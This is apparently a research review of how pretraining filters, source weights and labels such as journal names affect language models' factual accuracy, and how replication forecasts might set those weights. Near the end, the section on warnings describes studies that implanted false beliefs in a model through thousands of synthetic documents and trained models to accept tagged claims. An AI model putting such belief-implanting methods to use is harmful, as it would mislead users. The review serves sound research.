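The FineWeb-Edu filter removed about 91% of the tokens in a corpus that had already passed rule-based filters. If it dropped pages without regard to which facts they contained, a fact that appeared on 30 pages would have a 94% chance of surviving on at least one of them, while a fact that appeared on three pages would have a 25% chance. Surviving facts would also appear less often, which makes them harder for a model to recall.

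This loss of rare facts matters only if the developer could have trained on the whole corpus. If the developer had only enough computing power for a tenth of it, choosing that tenth at random would lose just as many rare facts. The educational filter might then keep more facts overall than random selection, since a page from a textbook probably contains more facts than a page of adverts.

However, filters drop more pages on some subjects than on others. Compared with the original corpus, FineWeb-Edu has much more text about education, history and culture, and less about business, law, entertainment, travel and places. The model trained on it was better at predicting Wikipedia articles and academic papers, and worse at predicting social media and general web pages. A filter that improves a model's exam results may therefore worsen its answers about television episodes or small towns. Klimaszewski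 and Andruszkiewicz also found that the filter's scores differed widely between subjects, with science among the highest.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) shows how much a model can lose when a subject is filtered out of its training data. To test filtering as a way of keeping dangerous knowledge out of models, the researchers trained models without most medical text. These models scored close to random guessing on two medical exams, but about as well as models trained on unfiltered text on subjects unrelated to medicine. The effect grew with the computing power used in training, so larger training runs did not make up for the missing text. Ordinary quality filters are much less thorough, but a strict one could have a similar effect on a subject whose pages mostly look informal or badly written.

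Longpre and colleagues removed one kind of source at a time from the Pile, a public corpus of web text, papers, books and code, to measure how much each contributes. Removing PubMed, which made up 15% of the corpus, worsened answers to biomedical questions by 5.8%. Removing the other academic papers improved answers to academic questions by 2.2%, whereas removing Common Crawl worsened them by 5.9%. Longpre and colleagues think that books and the wider web cover many academic topics well enough to make up for the missing papers. Their academic questions may also have been too easy to require research papers.

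These results suggest that weighting by prestige might help with specialised medical questions but could hurt elsewhere if it displaced web text. This is uncertain because the models were small and Longpre and colleagues trained only one model for each source they removed.

### Whether large models need filters

Mohri and colleagues argue that developers will eventually do better without any filter. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it and trained models of different sizes on each for many passes. A model with 15 million parameters did better with most of the filtered versions than with the unfiltered sample. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best with the unfiltered sample.

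They also tested how much junk a model could tolerate by adding documents with their words in random order, which made up as much as eight-ninths of the training text. Small models got worse, but with enough training a 330-million-parameter model got better in every case except the most extreme, where it was still improving when the run ended. A scrambled document still shows which words tend to occur together, such as "France" and "Paris".

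Developers can't yet stop filtering on this basis. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of Common Crawl would start to beat filtering it with a standard set of rules at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. They also measured how well models predict text, not how many facts the models get right.

Their distinction between junk and falsehood matters more for truthfulness. If a model reads often enough that Copenhagen is the capital of France, they expect it to learn this, because nothing about the form of the sentence marks it as false. Krestnikov's experiments with consistent errors in mathematics support this. Quality filters therefore mostly remove text that a large model could learn to ignore, and leave in well-written false claims, which can mislead a model of any size.

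Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages that mentioned rare keywords from MMLU questions, then had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, biology and medical genetics, supporting pages were 12 to 16 times as common as contradicting ones, and in world religions they found no contradicting pages. A model that followed the majority of pages would do well on these subjects.

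This was a very small check, and exam questions have settled answers. The ratio would be quite different for a disputed finding, such as the link between the gene variant and depression, or for a popular superstition. Mohri and colleagues accept that a model trained on unfiltered text would probably still learn some inaccuracies.

### Popular misconceptions

TruthfulQA would be a natural way to test whether filtering makes a model less likely to repeat popular falsehoods, but researchers who compare filters rarely use it. Neither Longpre and colleagues nor Zhuang and colleagues included it in their main tests. The nearest results come from models trained on specialised corpora. One of these models, Galactica, did only slightly better than random guessing on TruthfulQA.

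A quality filter wouldn't necessarily make a model more accurate. It could keep a well-written folklore page that says breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and an encyclopedia article that describes the belief, but remove informal pages that make fun of it. An educational filter probably also removes many horoscopes and miracle cures, which may help. The net effect could be positive or negative, and an MMLU score wouldn't show which.

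### Training on accurate text

Nayeon Lee and colleagues found in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022) that training models further on Wikipedia, a source that is almost always right, did not guarantee fewer factual errors. They gave models the beginning of a passage, let them continue it, and compared the names, numbers and claims in the result with Wikipedia.

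One reason is that developers cut long documents into pieces for training. A piece might begin, "She won the prize in 1911", with no mention of Marie Curie, so the model may attribute the prize to the wrong person. Lee and colleagues put the article's title before each sentence and trained the model mainly on the later part of the sentence, which is more likely to contain the fact. With these changes, further training on the same text greatly reduced errors.

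Lee and colleagues also reduced errors without any training, by making the model's word choices less random towards the end of each sentence. A model usually picks each word partly at random from the most probable ones, which makes the text more varied but can replace a correct name with one that is only plausible. Larger models also made fewer errors than smaller ones.

Journal articles probably have the same problem with missing names. A results section may refer to "the treatment group" for pages without naming the drug. Training on such a section five times would more reliably teach the model the style of results sections than what the drug does.

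### Guessing

A model that doesn't know a fact can still avoid a false statement by declining to answer, and developers can change this behaviour a great deal after pretraining. During post-training, Abdin and colleagues trained phi-4 to decline questions that it would probably get wrong. Before post-training, the model answered about 90% of SimpleQA questions wrongly and about 7% correctly. Afterwards, it was far more truthful but answered fewer questions correctly, with about 16% wrong, 3% correct and the rest declined.

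Leading models still differ widely in their hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, which reflect how often they guess when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in two updates from late 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

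A model that answers more questions correctly doesn't necessarily guess less when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Claude Fable 5.1 with an accuracy of 68% and an overall score of 46, which means it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Its rate of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right was therefore about 69%, even higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's. Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 54 and rate of 11% imply that it answered only about 59% of the questions correctly. It ranks first because it declined to answer most of the others.

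These differences can't be attributed to filtering, because the companies don't publish their training corpora and they use different post-training methods as well as different text. Artificial Analysis (2025) has suggested a possible cause only for high accuracy. xAI's Grok 4 had the most correct answers when the test launched, and Artificial Analysis suggested that the model's size and pretraining compute might be responsible.

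Most filtering experiments would not detect a change in how often a model guesses. On a multiple-choice exam, a model gets no credit for declining to answer, and researchers usually just check which option it assigns the highest probability. Suppose filtering leaves a model with 5% more correct answers but also makes it write in the confident tone of an encyclopedia even when it is guessing. Its exam score would rise, but it might also invent a biography more often when asked about an obscure person.

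## Telling the model where a text came from

Filters and weights both require the developer to decide in advance which journals deserve more trust. A developer could instead train the model on both depression papers equally often and put the journal's name in front of each. The model might then learn for itself how much to rely on *Nature* and how much on the specialist journal. Experiments with web addresses and artificial labels show that models learn from such labels, but they are weaker evidence that a journal's name would teach a model which papers are true.

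### Web addresses during pretraining

Metadata is information about a document, such as its source or topic. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the website in front of each web page for the first 90% of pretraining. The model received this label as input but did not have to predict it. They left the labels out for the last 10% because users don't usually say which website an answer should come from. A model trained with labels throughout scored 5.4 points lower than an ordinary model on tests without labels.

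In the main comparison, Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text from the DataComp-LM contest. Labels raised the average score on ten tests from 55.7% to 56.7%. A model trained without labels needed 240 billion tokens to do as well, so labels reduced the training text needed by a third. Labels also improved results with two other web corpora and in models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters.

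Unlike most work on filtering, this study included TruthfulQA. The score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, a gain of about 27 of the 817 questions. This is weak evidence that the model had learned to distrust unreliable websites, because other ways of improving a model produced most of the same gain. The ordinary model with 240 billion tokens scored 37.8%, and so did one trained on more strictly filtered text. Gao and colleagues also trained each model only once.

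The researchers could steer the finished model by putting a web address before a question. They compared the addresses of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts, and Fact Monster, a trivia site.

| Test | No address | 4chan | Fact Monster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 54.7% | 53.6% | 60.9% |
| School science, easier questions | 69.6% | 66.7% | 70.7% |
| School science, harder questions | 43.2% | 41.1% | 45.7% |
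| School science with general knowledge | 48.4% | 47.8% | 52.4% |

Neither address gives any information about the answers, so the model must have learned to respond differently depending on the apparent source. But a trivia site's address may just signal that a quiz question follows, in which case the gain has little to do with reliability.

Made-up web addresses also helped. When the researchers invented a suitable website for each test, such as a quiz site for science questions, the average score rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. The same addresses barely affected the ordinary model. A model can't have learned anything about a site that doesn't exist, so the effect must come from the words in the site's name. A worthless journal with an impressive name might benefit in the same way.

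### Which labels help

When Gao and colleagues replaced each website's name with a random string, the average score after training was still 56.7%. The labels therefore help as long as they show which documents belong together, even if they contain no information about a site's reputation. Labels with just the ending of the address, such as "org", helped less, while short descriptions of each page's topic did almost as well as the website's name.

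Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may learn which sources are useful and prioritise them, or the labels may help it organise the training text without giving it any information about quality. The random strings don't show which explanation is right, because a model could learn from the documents carrying a string that the string marks a reliable source.

In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) compared more kinds of label. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and averaged their scores on nine tests, none of which measured truthfulness.

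| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Educational score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Educational score, finer scale | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 fixed combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 |
| Five blank tokens, the same for every document | 47.1 |

With the full address or the finer educational score, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's final result. Broad category labels made no noticeable difference. Using the address and the finer score together sped up learning at first, but this advantage faded.

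By analogy, telling a model which quarter of the journal rankings a paper came from would probably do little, but the journal's name or exact SJR might help. The analogy is imperfect because FineWeb-Edu had already dropped low-scoring pages, so the three levels separated only fairly good pages from better ones. The blank tokens are another reason for caution, because they produced two-fifths of the gain from the full address despite carrying no information about any document.

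### When labels make a model worse

A model that always has a label may not learn to work without one. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this with artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*. Each string of symbols came from one of 32 grammars, and half the training strings had a label in front that partly or fully identified the grammar. The researchers then gave the models the start of a new string, without a label, and checked whether the models completed it grammatically.

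| Information in the label | Correct after 5 symbols | Correct after 10 | Correct after 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Three of five parts | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five parts | 0% | 74% | 83% |

The models trained with detailed labels had not learned to infer the grammar from a few symbols. When they had more symbols, they did about as well as the ordinary model or better.

Questions to a chatbot, such as "Does this gene variant cause depression?", are often too short to indicate whether the answer should follow a journal, a newspaper or a forum. Gao and colleagues' final stage without labels should reduce this problem, but their main results don't show that it does, because they put five worked examples before each test question. This made the prompts long, and Higuchi and colleagues would expect labels to help when prompts are long.

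### Labels and rare facts

Labels can also help a model store facts that it would otherwise fail to store when they are mixed with less useful text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies that gave each person's birthday, university, employer and so on. They estimated how many bits of this information a model stored per parameter.

In one set of experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li took only an eighth of the training tokens from the biographies they wanted the model to learn. The rest were junk: biographies of 100 million other people, so many that the model had little chance of learning about any of them. Although each person in the useful set still appeared 100 times in training, the model stored about 20 times less information about them than a model trained without the junk. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token before every useful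 biography, the reduction was only twofold. When each person appeared 300 times instead of 100, a model trained with the token stored as much as one trained without junk, while a model trained without the token still stored about three times less.

The model learned to prioritize storing text with this token, without any explanation of what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that website names would work the same way in a real corpus. A developer could then keep the junk, along with any rare facts it contains, instead of filtering it out.

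However, the junk biographies were not false, and they never contradicted the useful ones because they described different people. The useful biographies differed in that their facts were repeated. When the junk consisted of variations on the lives of only 1,000 people, it did no harm. The experiment shows that a model can learn from a label which facts will recur, not which are true. Claims from famous journals recur often because other authors cite them, so a journal's name might help a model remember those claims whether or not they replicated.

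### Learning which source to believe

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) used labels that distinguished true statements from false ones. They trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on documents that gave famous people random aliases. One document might define "xyz" as Cleopatra, while another asked what xyz did and gave the answer "queen". Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as the labels. Definitions with the first string always agreed with the answers in other documents, and those with the second never did.

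The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, this time without questions or answers. The model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable string. It could tell which new definitions to rely on only from how reliable each string had been in the earlier documents. The effect was small but grew with model size, first becoming noticeable at a billion parameters.

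This is the best evidence that a model could learn from a journal's record, but the same paper also has the best evidence of how this could go wrong. A further experiment varied how often the definitions with each string were right. When they were right half the time for both strings, the string made no difference, and the model relied more on definitions that agreed with the other documents. When definitions with the first string were right 95% of the time and those with the second only 5%, the model absorbed false definitions with the first string more than true ones with the second. It did so even though the questions and answers in its training text contradicted the false definitions. Similarly, a journal with a very good record could lend credibility to its occasional false claims, despite later papers that contradict them.

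Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that they used only toy datasets. They also couldn't explain why the model, when asked directly for the name behind an alias, did better with definitions that carried a new string than with those that carried the reliable one. A real paper offers many clues besides the label, such as its sample size and methods, and a journal's record is never as clear as 95% against 5%.

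### Clusters of truthful authors

A model may learn which sources are truthful even without labels. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that truthful authors share traits, such as writing formally and agreeing on certain facts. A model that learns to recognise these authors can imitate them on topics where it would otherwise repeat a popular falsehood.

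Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an early open chatbot. After further training on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, it answered 74% of the other questions truthfully, up from 39%. Human graders were stricter but found a similar improvement, from 32% to 58%. The training questions contained no facts that would help with the test questions. Training on ordinary trivia instead didn't improve truthfulness, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain. The researchers acknowledge that part of the gain may come from a shortcut, since "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

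To test where this ability comes from, they trained small models from scratch on sums by imaginary authors. Each arithmetic symbol had a true meaning and a false one, and each sum began with its author's name. In one version, some authors nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. In the other, every author was right about some symbols and wrong about the rest, and no two authors were right about the same symbols. The models could reliably extend an author's truthfulness to symbols they had not seen that author use, but only in the first version.

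Scientific journals look more like the second version. Prestigious journals seem to do well in clinical trials and badly in psychiatric genetics, and the differences in most other fields are small or uncertain. Writing style also distinguishes *Nature* from a good specialist journal less clearly than it distinguishes a health agency from a conspiracy site. A model may therefore learn to recognise scientific writing in general as truthful without learning which journals are better.

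### Warnings on false documents

If models learned less from documents labelled untrustworthy, a developer could label retracted papers instead of removing them from the corpus. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that such warnings have a surprisingly weak effect. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to accept 24 false claims, using 40,000 artificial documents for each. Some claims were plausible, such as a golfer turning down a contract, and others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

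In one experiment, researchers began every training document with a warning that someone had inserted the document to make models believe something false. A longer version also pointed out which parts were untrue. Both warnings weakened the model's belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the others. When the researchers showed the model such a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily identified it as untrustworthy, yet training on these documents still changed its answers.

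Another experiment came closer to testing prestige. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none. All three versions worked equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday language made the documents somewhat less convincing, but it also made them more generic.

These results may not carry over to a real corpus, where a retracted claim might appear in one paper and a few dozen citations rather than in 40,000 documents that all agree. The model also had no earlier examples from which to learn that the warnings were reliable. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes that 5–10% of the text for later training consist of false claims marked as false and paired with correct information. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that most of any benefit would have to come from the correct information.

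Training can, however, make a label affect what a model accepts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept statements inside a particular tag. These models still defended a false tagged statement after two rebuttals in 47–55% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. The trained models' internal activity also showed almost no sign that the tagged statement was false.

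### When sources conflict in the prompt

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, so their input often includes the name of the source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting statements about an invented person, place or product, each from an invented source, and measured how the source changed the model's choice. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. All 13 also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, although circulation and follower counts, like citation counts, measure attention rather than accuracy.

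Repetition overrode these preferences. When one social media user's statement appeared twice, every model preferred it to the government's. Instructing models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preferences. If pretraining works similarly, a trusted label would do little to help a correction that appears once compete with a false claim that appears hundreds of times.

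Other studies have used real sources. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), swapping the outlet names on news stories changed which stories the models selected, even when the models were told not to favour any outlet. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that how far models moved towards a claim barely correlated with its source's actual reliability (0.09). It correlated much more strongly with the models' own ratings of the source (0.46), but these ratings were only moderately accurate (0.41). Larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at judging sources.

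Models can follow a source even when they have been told it is useless. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave models four-option questions with a predicted answer and stated how often such predictions were right. Two models moved towards the predicted answer even when the stated accuracy was 25%, which is no better than chance, or 0%, which should have counted against that answer.

Academic prestige affects models' judgements too. In *Prestige over merit* (2025), a language model reviewed identical manuscripts under different authors' names and affiliations. It rated their quality lower in every field when the listed authors came from less prestigious institutions. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites several other studies in which models acting as reviewers favoured elite institutions and prominent authors. Journal names have received less attention. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026)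 uses a prompt that attributes misleading statements to a biography in *Nature*, but the prompt also mentions "verified documents", so it can't isolate the effect of the journal's name.

### What a journal's name would teach

A model that is told which journal a text came from could learn real differences in reliability, or it could learn to treat claims as true because their source is prestigious. The evidence favours the second outcome, although the effect on most answers may be small.

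Pretraining doesn't compare claims with reality, so a source label looks reliable to the model if the text that carries it agrees with the rest of the corpus. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that papers citing findings that failed to replicate rarely mention the failure. Those citations would therefore make the journals that published the findings look reliable. Papers in ordinary journals may rarely be contradicted either, so those journals' names could look about as reliable as *Nature*'s. But far more documents would agree with *Nature*'s claims, and a model that has read about *Nature*'s reputation elsewhere may favour it from the start.

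Labels are more likely to work where later papers confirm or contradict earlier ones. If later trials usually confirm those in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the corpus contains both, a model could learn that the journal's trials are reliable. It would be harder for a model to learn to distrust a predatory journal, because few scientists publish rebuttals of what such journals print. A journal's name is also the same label for every subject the journal covers. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) raises a similar problem with ratings of news sites, which don't reflect that a source can be credible on one claim and not on another.

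Even so, a label has an advantage over a heavy weight or a filter because it keeps the specialist journal's paper on depression in the corpus without reducing its share of the text. Training software cuts long papers into pieces, so the developer would need to repeat the label on each piece. Nayeon Lee and colleagues put article titles before sentences from Wikipedia because of the same problem. The repeated labels would take up little space, since a 10-token label on each half of an 8,000-token paper would add only 0.25% to its length.

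No one appears to have pretrained a model with journal names and then tested it on claims with known replication outcomes. A good experiment would compare three versions of a model: one trained with the real names, one with a random string in place of each name, and one with no labels. The random strings would let the model learn from each journal's record but not from its reputation. If only the real names made the model accept more claims from famous journals, reputation would be the likely cause.

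The experimenters would also need to compare the model's answers with how often each journal's findings replicate. Suppose half of the tested claims from *Nature* and half of those from the specialist journals had replicated, and the model accepted 50% of each group when the question didn't name a journal. If naming the journal raised the acceptance rate to 65% for *Nature* and lowered it to 40% for the specialist journals, the model would have learned to treat prestige as evidence of truth.

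## Other signals of reliability that could set the weights

A developer could keep the source weight but base it on a signal other than the journal's name. To be worth using, that signal would have to separate sound findings from unsound ones better than journal rank does, exist for most papers in the corpus, and be practical to apply to millions of them.

### Expert forecasts of replication

Experts can tell some of the weak papers in a journal from the strong ones. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues gave 162 social scientists $50 each to bet on whether 41 online experiments would replicate. All 41 were published in *PNAS*, a prestigious journal, between 2015 and 2018. The researchers used the final price of each bet as a forecast of the chance that the experiment would replicate.

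The researchers then repeated the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated (83%), compared with four of the bottom 12 (33%). The groups are small, so the real gap could be much narrower. A weight based on prestige would have been the same for all 41 papers.

The SCORE programme collected human forecasts for about 3,000 papers. One team, Replication Markets, used surveys and betting, and the other, repliCATS, had small groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives their success rates as 76% and 78%, on the metric that gave each team its highest rate. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) reports median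 rates of 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS. Only 37 replications were available to check the forecasts, so a rate of 76% has a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 87%.

*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* reports that the median correlation with replication across SCORE's human and machine forecasts was only 0.23, ranging from −0.10 to 0.47. A correlation of 0.23 explains about 5% of the variation, compared with 2.2% for Dougherty and Horne's model based on impact factor. In the earlier calculation, weighting by impact factor raised the share of replicable findings from 50% to at most 54%. Weighting by forecasts would raise it to about 56% with a correlation of 0.23, and to about 62% with a correlation of 0.47.

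Expert forecasts are also expensive. Holzmeister and colleagues' stakes came to about $200 per paper, so a million papers would cost $200 million, not counting the replications needed to settle the bets. Non-experts are cheaper but less accurate. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a psychology doctorate judged 27 findings and were right 59% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 67% when the researchers told them how strong the original evidence was, which suggests that a computer could get some of this information from the paper's statistics.

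### Machine forecasts

SCORE also paid for three automated systems, which used methods such as simulated betting markets and scores based on a paper's features. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems matched the general spread of expert opinion modestly well but could not tell replicable claims from the rest. The researchers had designed them to predict the experts' judgements, which may partly explain this failure.

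*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) gives an example of this kind of failure. Its simulated traders learned from 402 past replications, using 41 features of each claim, including its statistics, authors and journal. They bet on 30 new claims from SCORE. Every final price fell between 0.61 and 0.76, so the system predicted that all 30 would replicate, and 17 did. A developer who set weights from these prices would have given every paper nearly the same weight. The prices spread out when human experts traded alongside the simulated traders, but the combined market predicted only 16 of the 30 outcomes correctly.

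In 2025, the Center for Open Science, the nonprofit that coordinated SCORE's replications, opened the Predicting Replicability Challenge, a public competition in which teams gave each claim a probability of replicating. The organisers scored these forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the claim replicates, 0 if it doesn't).

Suppose a team gives the *Nature* paper on depression a 30% chance of holding up and the specialist paper a 70% chance. If the *Nature* finding fails and the specialist one holds up, each forecast is off by 0.3 and the Brier score is 0.09. If the reverse happens, each is off by 0.7 and the score is 0.49. A team that knows nothing can score 0.25 by answering 50% every time, so a useful forecaster has to score lower.

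The score penalizes overconfidence heavily. A team that picks the right outcome 65% of the time scores about 0.23 if it states 65% confidence, but a worse 0.29 if it states 90%. A developer who set weights from overconfident estimates would repeat some papers far too often.

| Round | Claims tested | Teams that beat 0.25 | Claims that replicated | Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths |
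|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 52% | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 55% | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 46% | 32 points |

*Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, reports that median accuracy rose from 51% in the first round to 63% in the second, when teams could train on the first round's outcomes.

The third round began in April 2026, and the results came out in August. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, got worse. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams may have expected too many successes because more claims had replicated in the earlier rounds. The claims also came from a different project, on health behaviour, whereas the earlier ones came from SCORE. With only 41 claims, chance could account for some of the decline.

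Weights based on these ratings could still be much more effective than weights based on journal prestige. In the second round, 78% of the top-rated claims replicated. At that accuracy, if a developer included each paper in the top-rated fifth five times, the share of replicable findings in the training papers would rise from 55% to about 65%. At the third round's accuracy, it would rise from 46% to about 53%. In the earlier illustration, giving top journals a weight of 5 raised the share by only 1.3 points.

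This comparison favours the forecasters, because the results use each team's best model, chosen after the outcomes were known. A developer would have to choose a model in advance. The bigger problem is that nearly all the training examples come from the social and behavioural sciences, and the third round suggests that skill may weaken even in a neighbouring field. Nobody has shown that these models would work on cell biology or chemistry.

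Machine forecasts may improve quickly. In November 2026, Alexander reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions about future events, but considers it unsettled how well this skill carries over to unusual ones. Replication forecasts would need careful testing, both for this reason and because a new model may have read the results of old replications during training.

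### What a replication forecast predicts

Even perfectly predicting which studies replicate wouldn't perfectly predict which findings are true. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, shows by simulation that an original study and one replication often contain too little information to determine whether the replication succeeded. Combining the two with methods that correct for bias in the original produced a significant effect in between 59% and 81% of SCORE's pairs.

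Lee makes a related objection to machine-learning models that Yang, Youyou and Uzzi trained on 96 psychology replications. The models predicted whether a replication team would judge its own attempt a success, and they were right 65% to 78% of the time. Lee argues that someone deciding how much to trust a claim should consider the old and new evidence together, and that a model trained to predict the team's judgment may be unreliable for this purpose. The objection applies to developers setting weights, because they too are deciding how much to trust a claim.

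### P-values and sample sizes

Forecasting replication from the original paper's statistics takes much less work. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, use little more than the p-values published in a field. They first estimate how large the field's true effects tend to be, allowing for journals publishing significant results more often. They then calculate how likely a finding with a given p-value is to be significant again in a study of the same size.

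| Original p-value | Experimental economics | Psychology | Social science in *Nature* and *Science* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| 0.005 | 46% | 44% | 33% |

To have an 80% chance, a finding needs a p-value of about 0.0001 or lower, depending on the field. Only a third of the *Nature* and *Science* findings met that standard, and fewer did in the other two groups.

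Vu and Faridani tested the method on 70 studies for which betting markets had also made forecasts. Its Brier score was 0.216, effectively tied with the markets' 0.220, but the markets needed dozens of experts. In psychology, both scored 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 from predicting 50% every time.

The same p-value is more reassuring in fields with larger samples. In economics, a result with a p-value of 0.05 has a 34% chance of being significant again if it comes from a randomised trial, and 43% to 50% if it comes from studies that use existing data. Sample size explains most of these differences. A developer would therefore need a separate estimate for each field, and would have none for papers without statistical tests.

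In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) trained models on data from four replication projects and found that sample size, effect size and the type of claim helped predict whether a finding would replicate. Simple effects replicated more often than interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another.

A finding that is unlikely to replicate can still be true. Vu and Faridani estimate that an effect in experimental economics with a p-value of 0.05 has a 16% chance of being close to zero. A failed replication of the same size raises that chance only to 21%, while a successful one lowers it to 2%. A developer who deleted every paper with a p-value near 0.05 would remove many real effects, along with exaggerated estimates of their size.

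### Preregistration and registered reports

Researchers preregister a study by publishing their plan before they collect the data, which makes it harder to change the analysis until something turns out significant. In a well-known 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, four laboratories reported that new findings replicated very well when researchers used large samples, preregistration and open materials. Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024), in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, objected that replicability was not the project's original subject and that the laboratories had not preregistered the relevant analyses, although the paper said they had.

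The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. In *Retraction Note* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024), the authors accept the retraction because of the false statements about preregistration but dispute the journal's other concerns. The retraction removes what looked like the best evidence that these practices work, though it doesn't show that they fail. Even that evidence didn't isolate the effect of the practices, because all four laboratories had followed them.

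Comparisons of published papers modestly support using preregistration as a signal of reliability. According to *Preregistration in practice*, preregistered psychology studies typically have larger samples, but they don't contain fewer statistical errors, and there is no robust evidence that preregistration stops researchers from searching their data for significant results. Researchers also often depart from their plans. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes an analysis in which only 15 of 92 published studies had followed theirs completely, so giving more weight to every paper labeled "preregistered" would also favor the 77 that hadn't.

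Registered reports are stricter because the journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. Neither the authors nor the editors can then make publication depend on a positive result. Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 44% of registered reports in psychology had positive results, compared with 96% of ordinary papers.

This is strong evidence of less selection, although it doesn't directly show that the positive findings replicate more often. In the earlier example of small studies, publishing every result would lower the average published effect from 0.50 to the true 0.2. Giving registered reports more weight would also expose a model to more failed hypotheses. But they are still a tiny part of the literature, so even a large weight wouldn't help with most questions.

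### Shared data and code

Sharing data mainly helps others check a paper's calculations. In SCORE, independent teams approximately reproduced the results of 91% of the tested papers that shared both data and code, but only 38% of those whose data they had to rebuild from public sources. However, data were available for only 24% of 600 papers, and results that can be reproduced from the same data won't necessarily replicate with new data.

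Shared files may also leave out important steps. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026), teams checked 64 recent articles from a leading journal and could fully reproduce 58% from the authors' cleaned data but only 28% from the raw data. A check that starts from the final dataset can therefore miss errors in removing participants or constructing variables.

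Language models have made such checks possible on a large scale. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran an automated check on 4,452 sets of data and code from five economics journals and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. With 78% of papers flagged, a developer couldn't set weights from the flag alone, and would also have to know whether each discrepancy changed the main result or only a rounded number in an appendix.

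### Evidence from the later literature

A developer can download a list of retracted papers cheaply, but it misses many unreliable ones.

Systematic reviews cover far more claims and can correct a striking first report. If 20 later studies of the gene variant found little or no effect, a review would present them alongside the *Nature* paper, so the model wouldn't just learn from whichever paper appeared most often in its training data. But a review can reproduce the selection bias in its sources. A review that averaged 20 of the small studies from the earlier example would still report an effect of about 0.50, and the large combined sample would make this wrong figure look precise.

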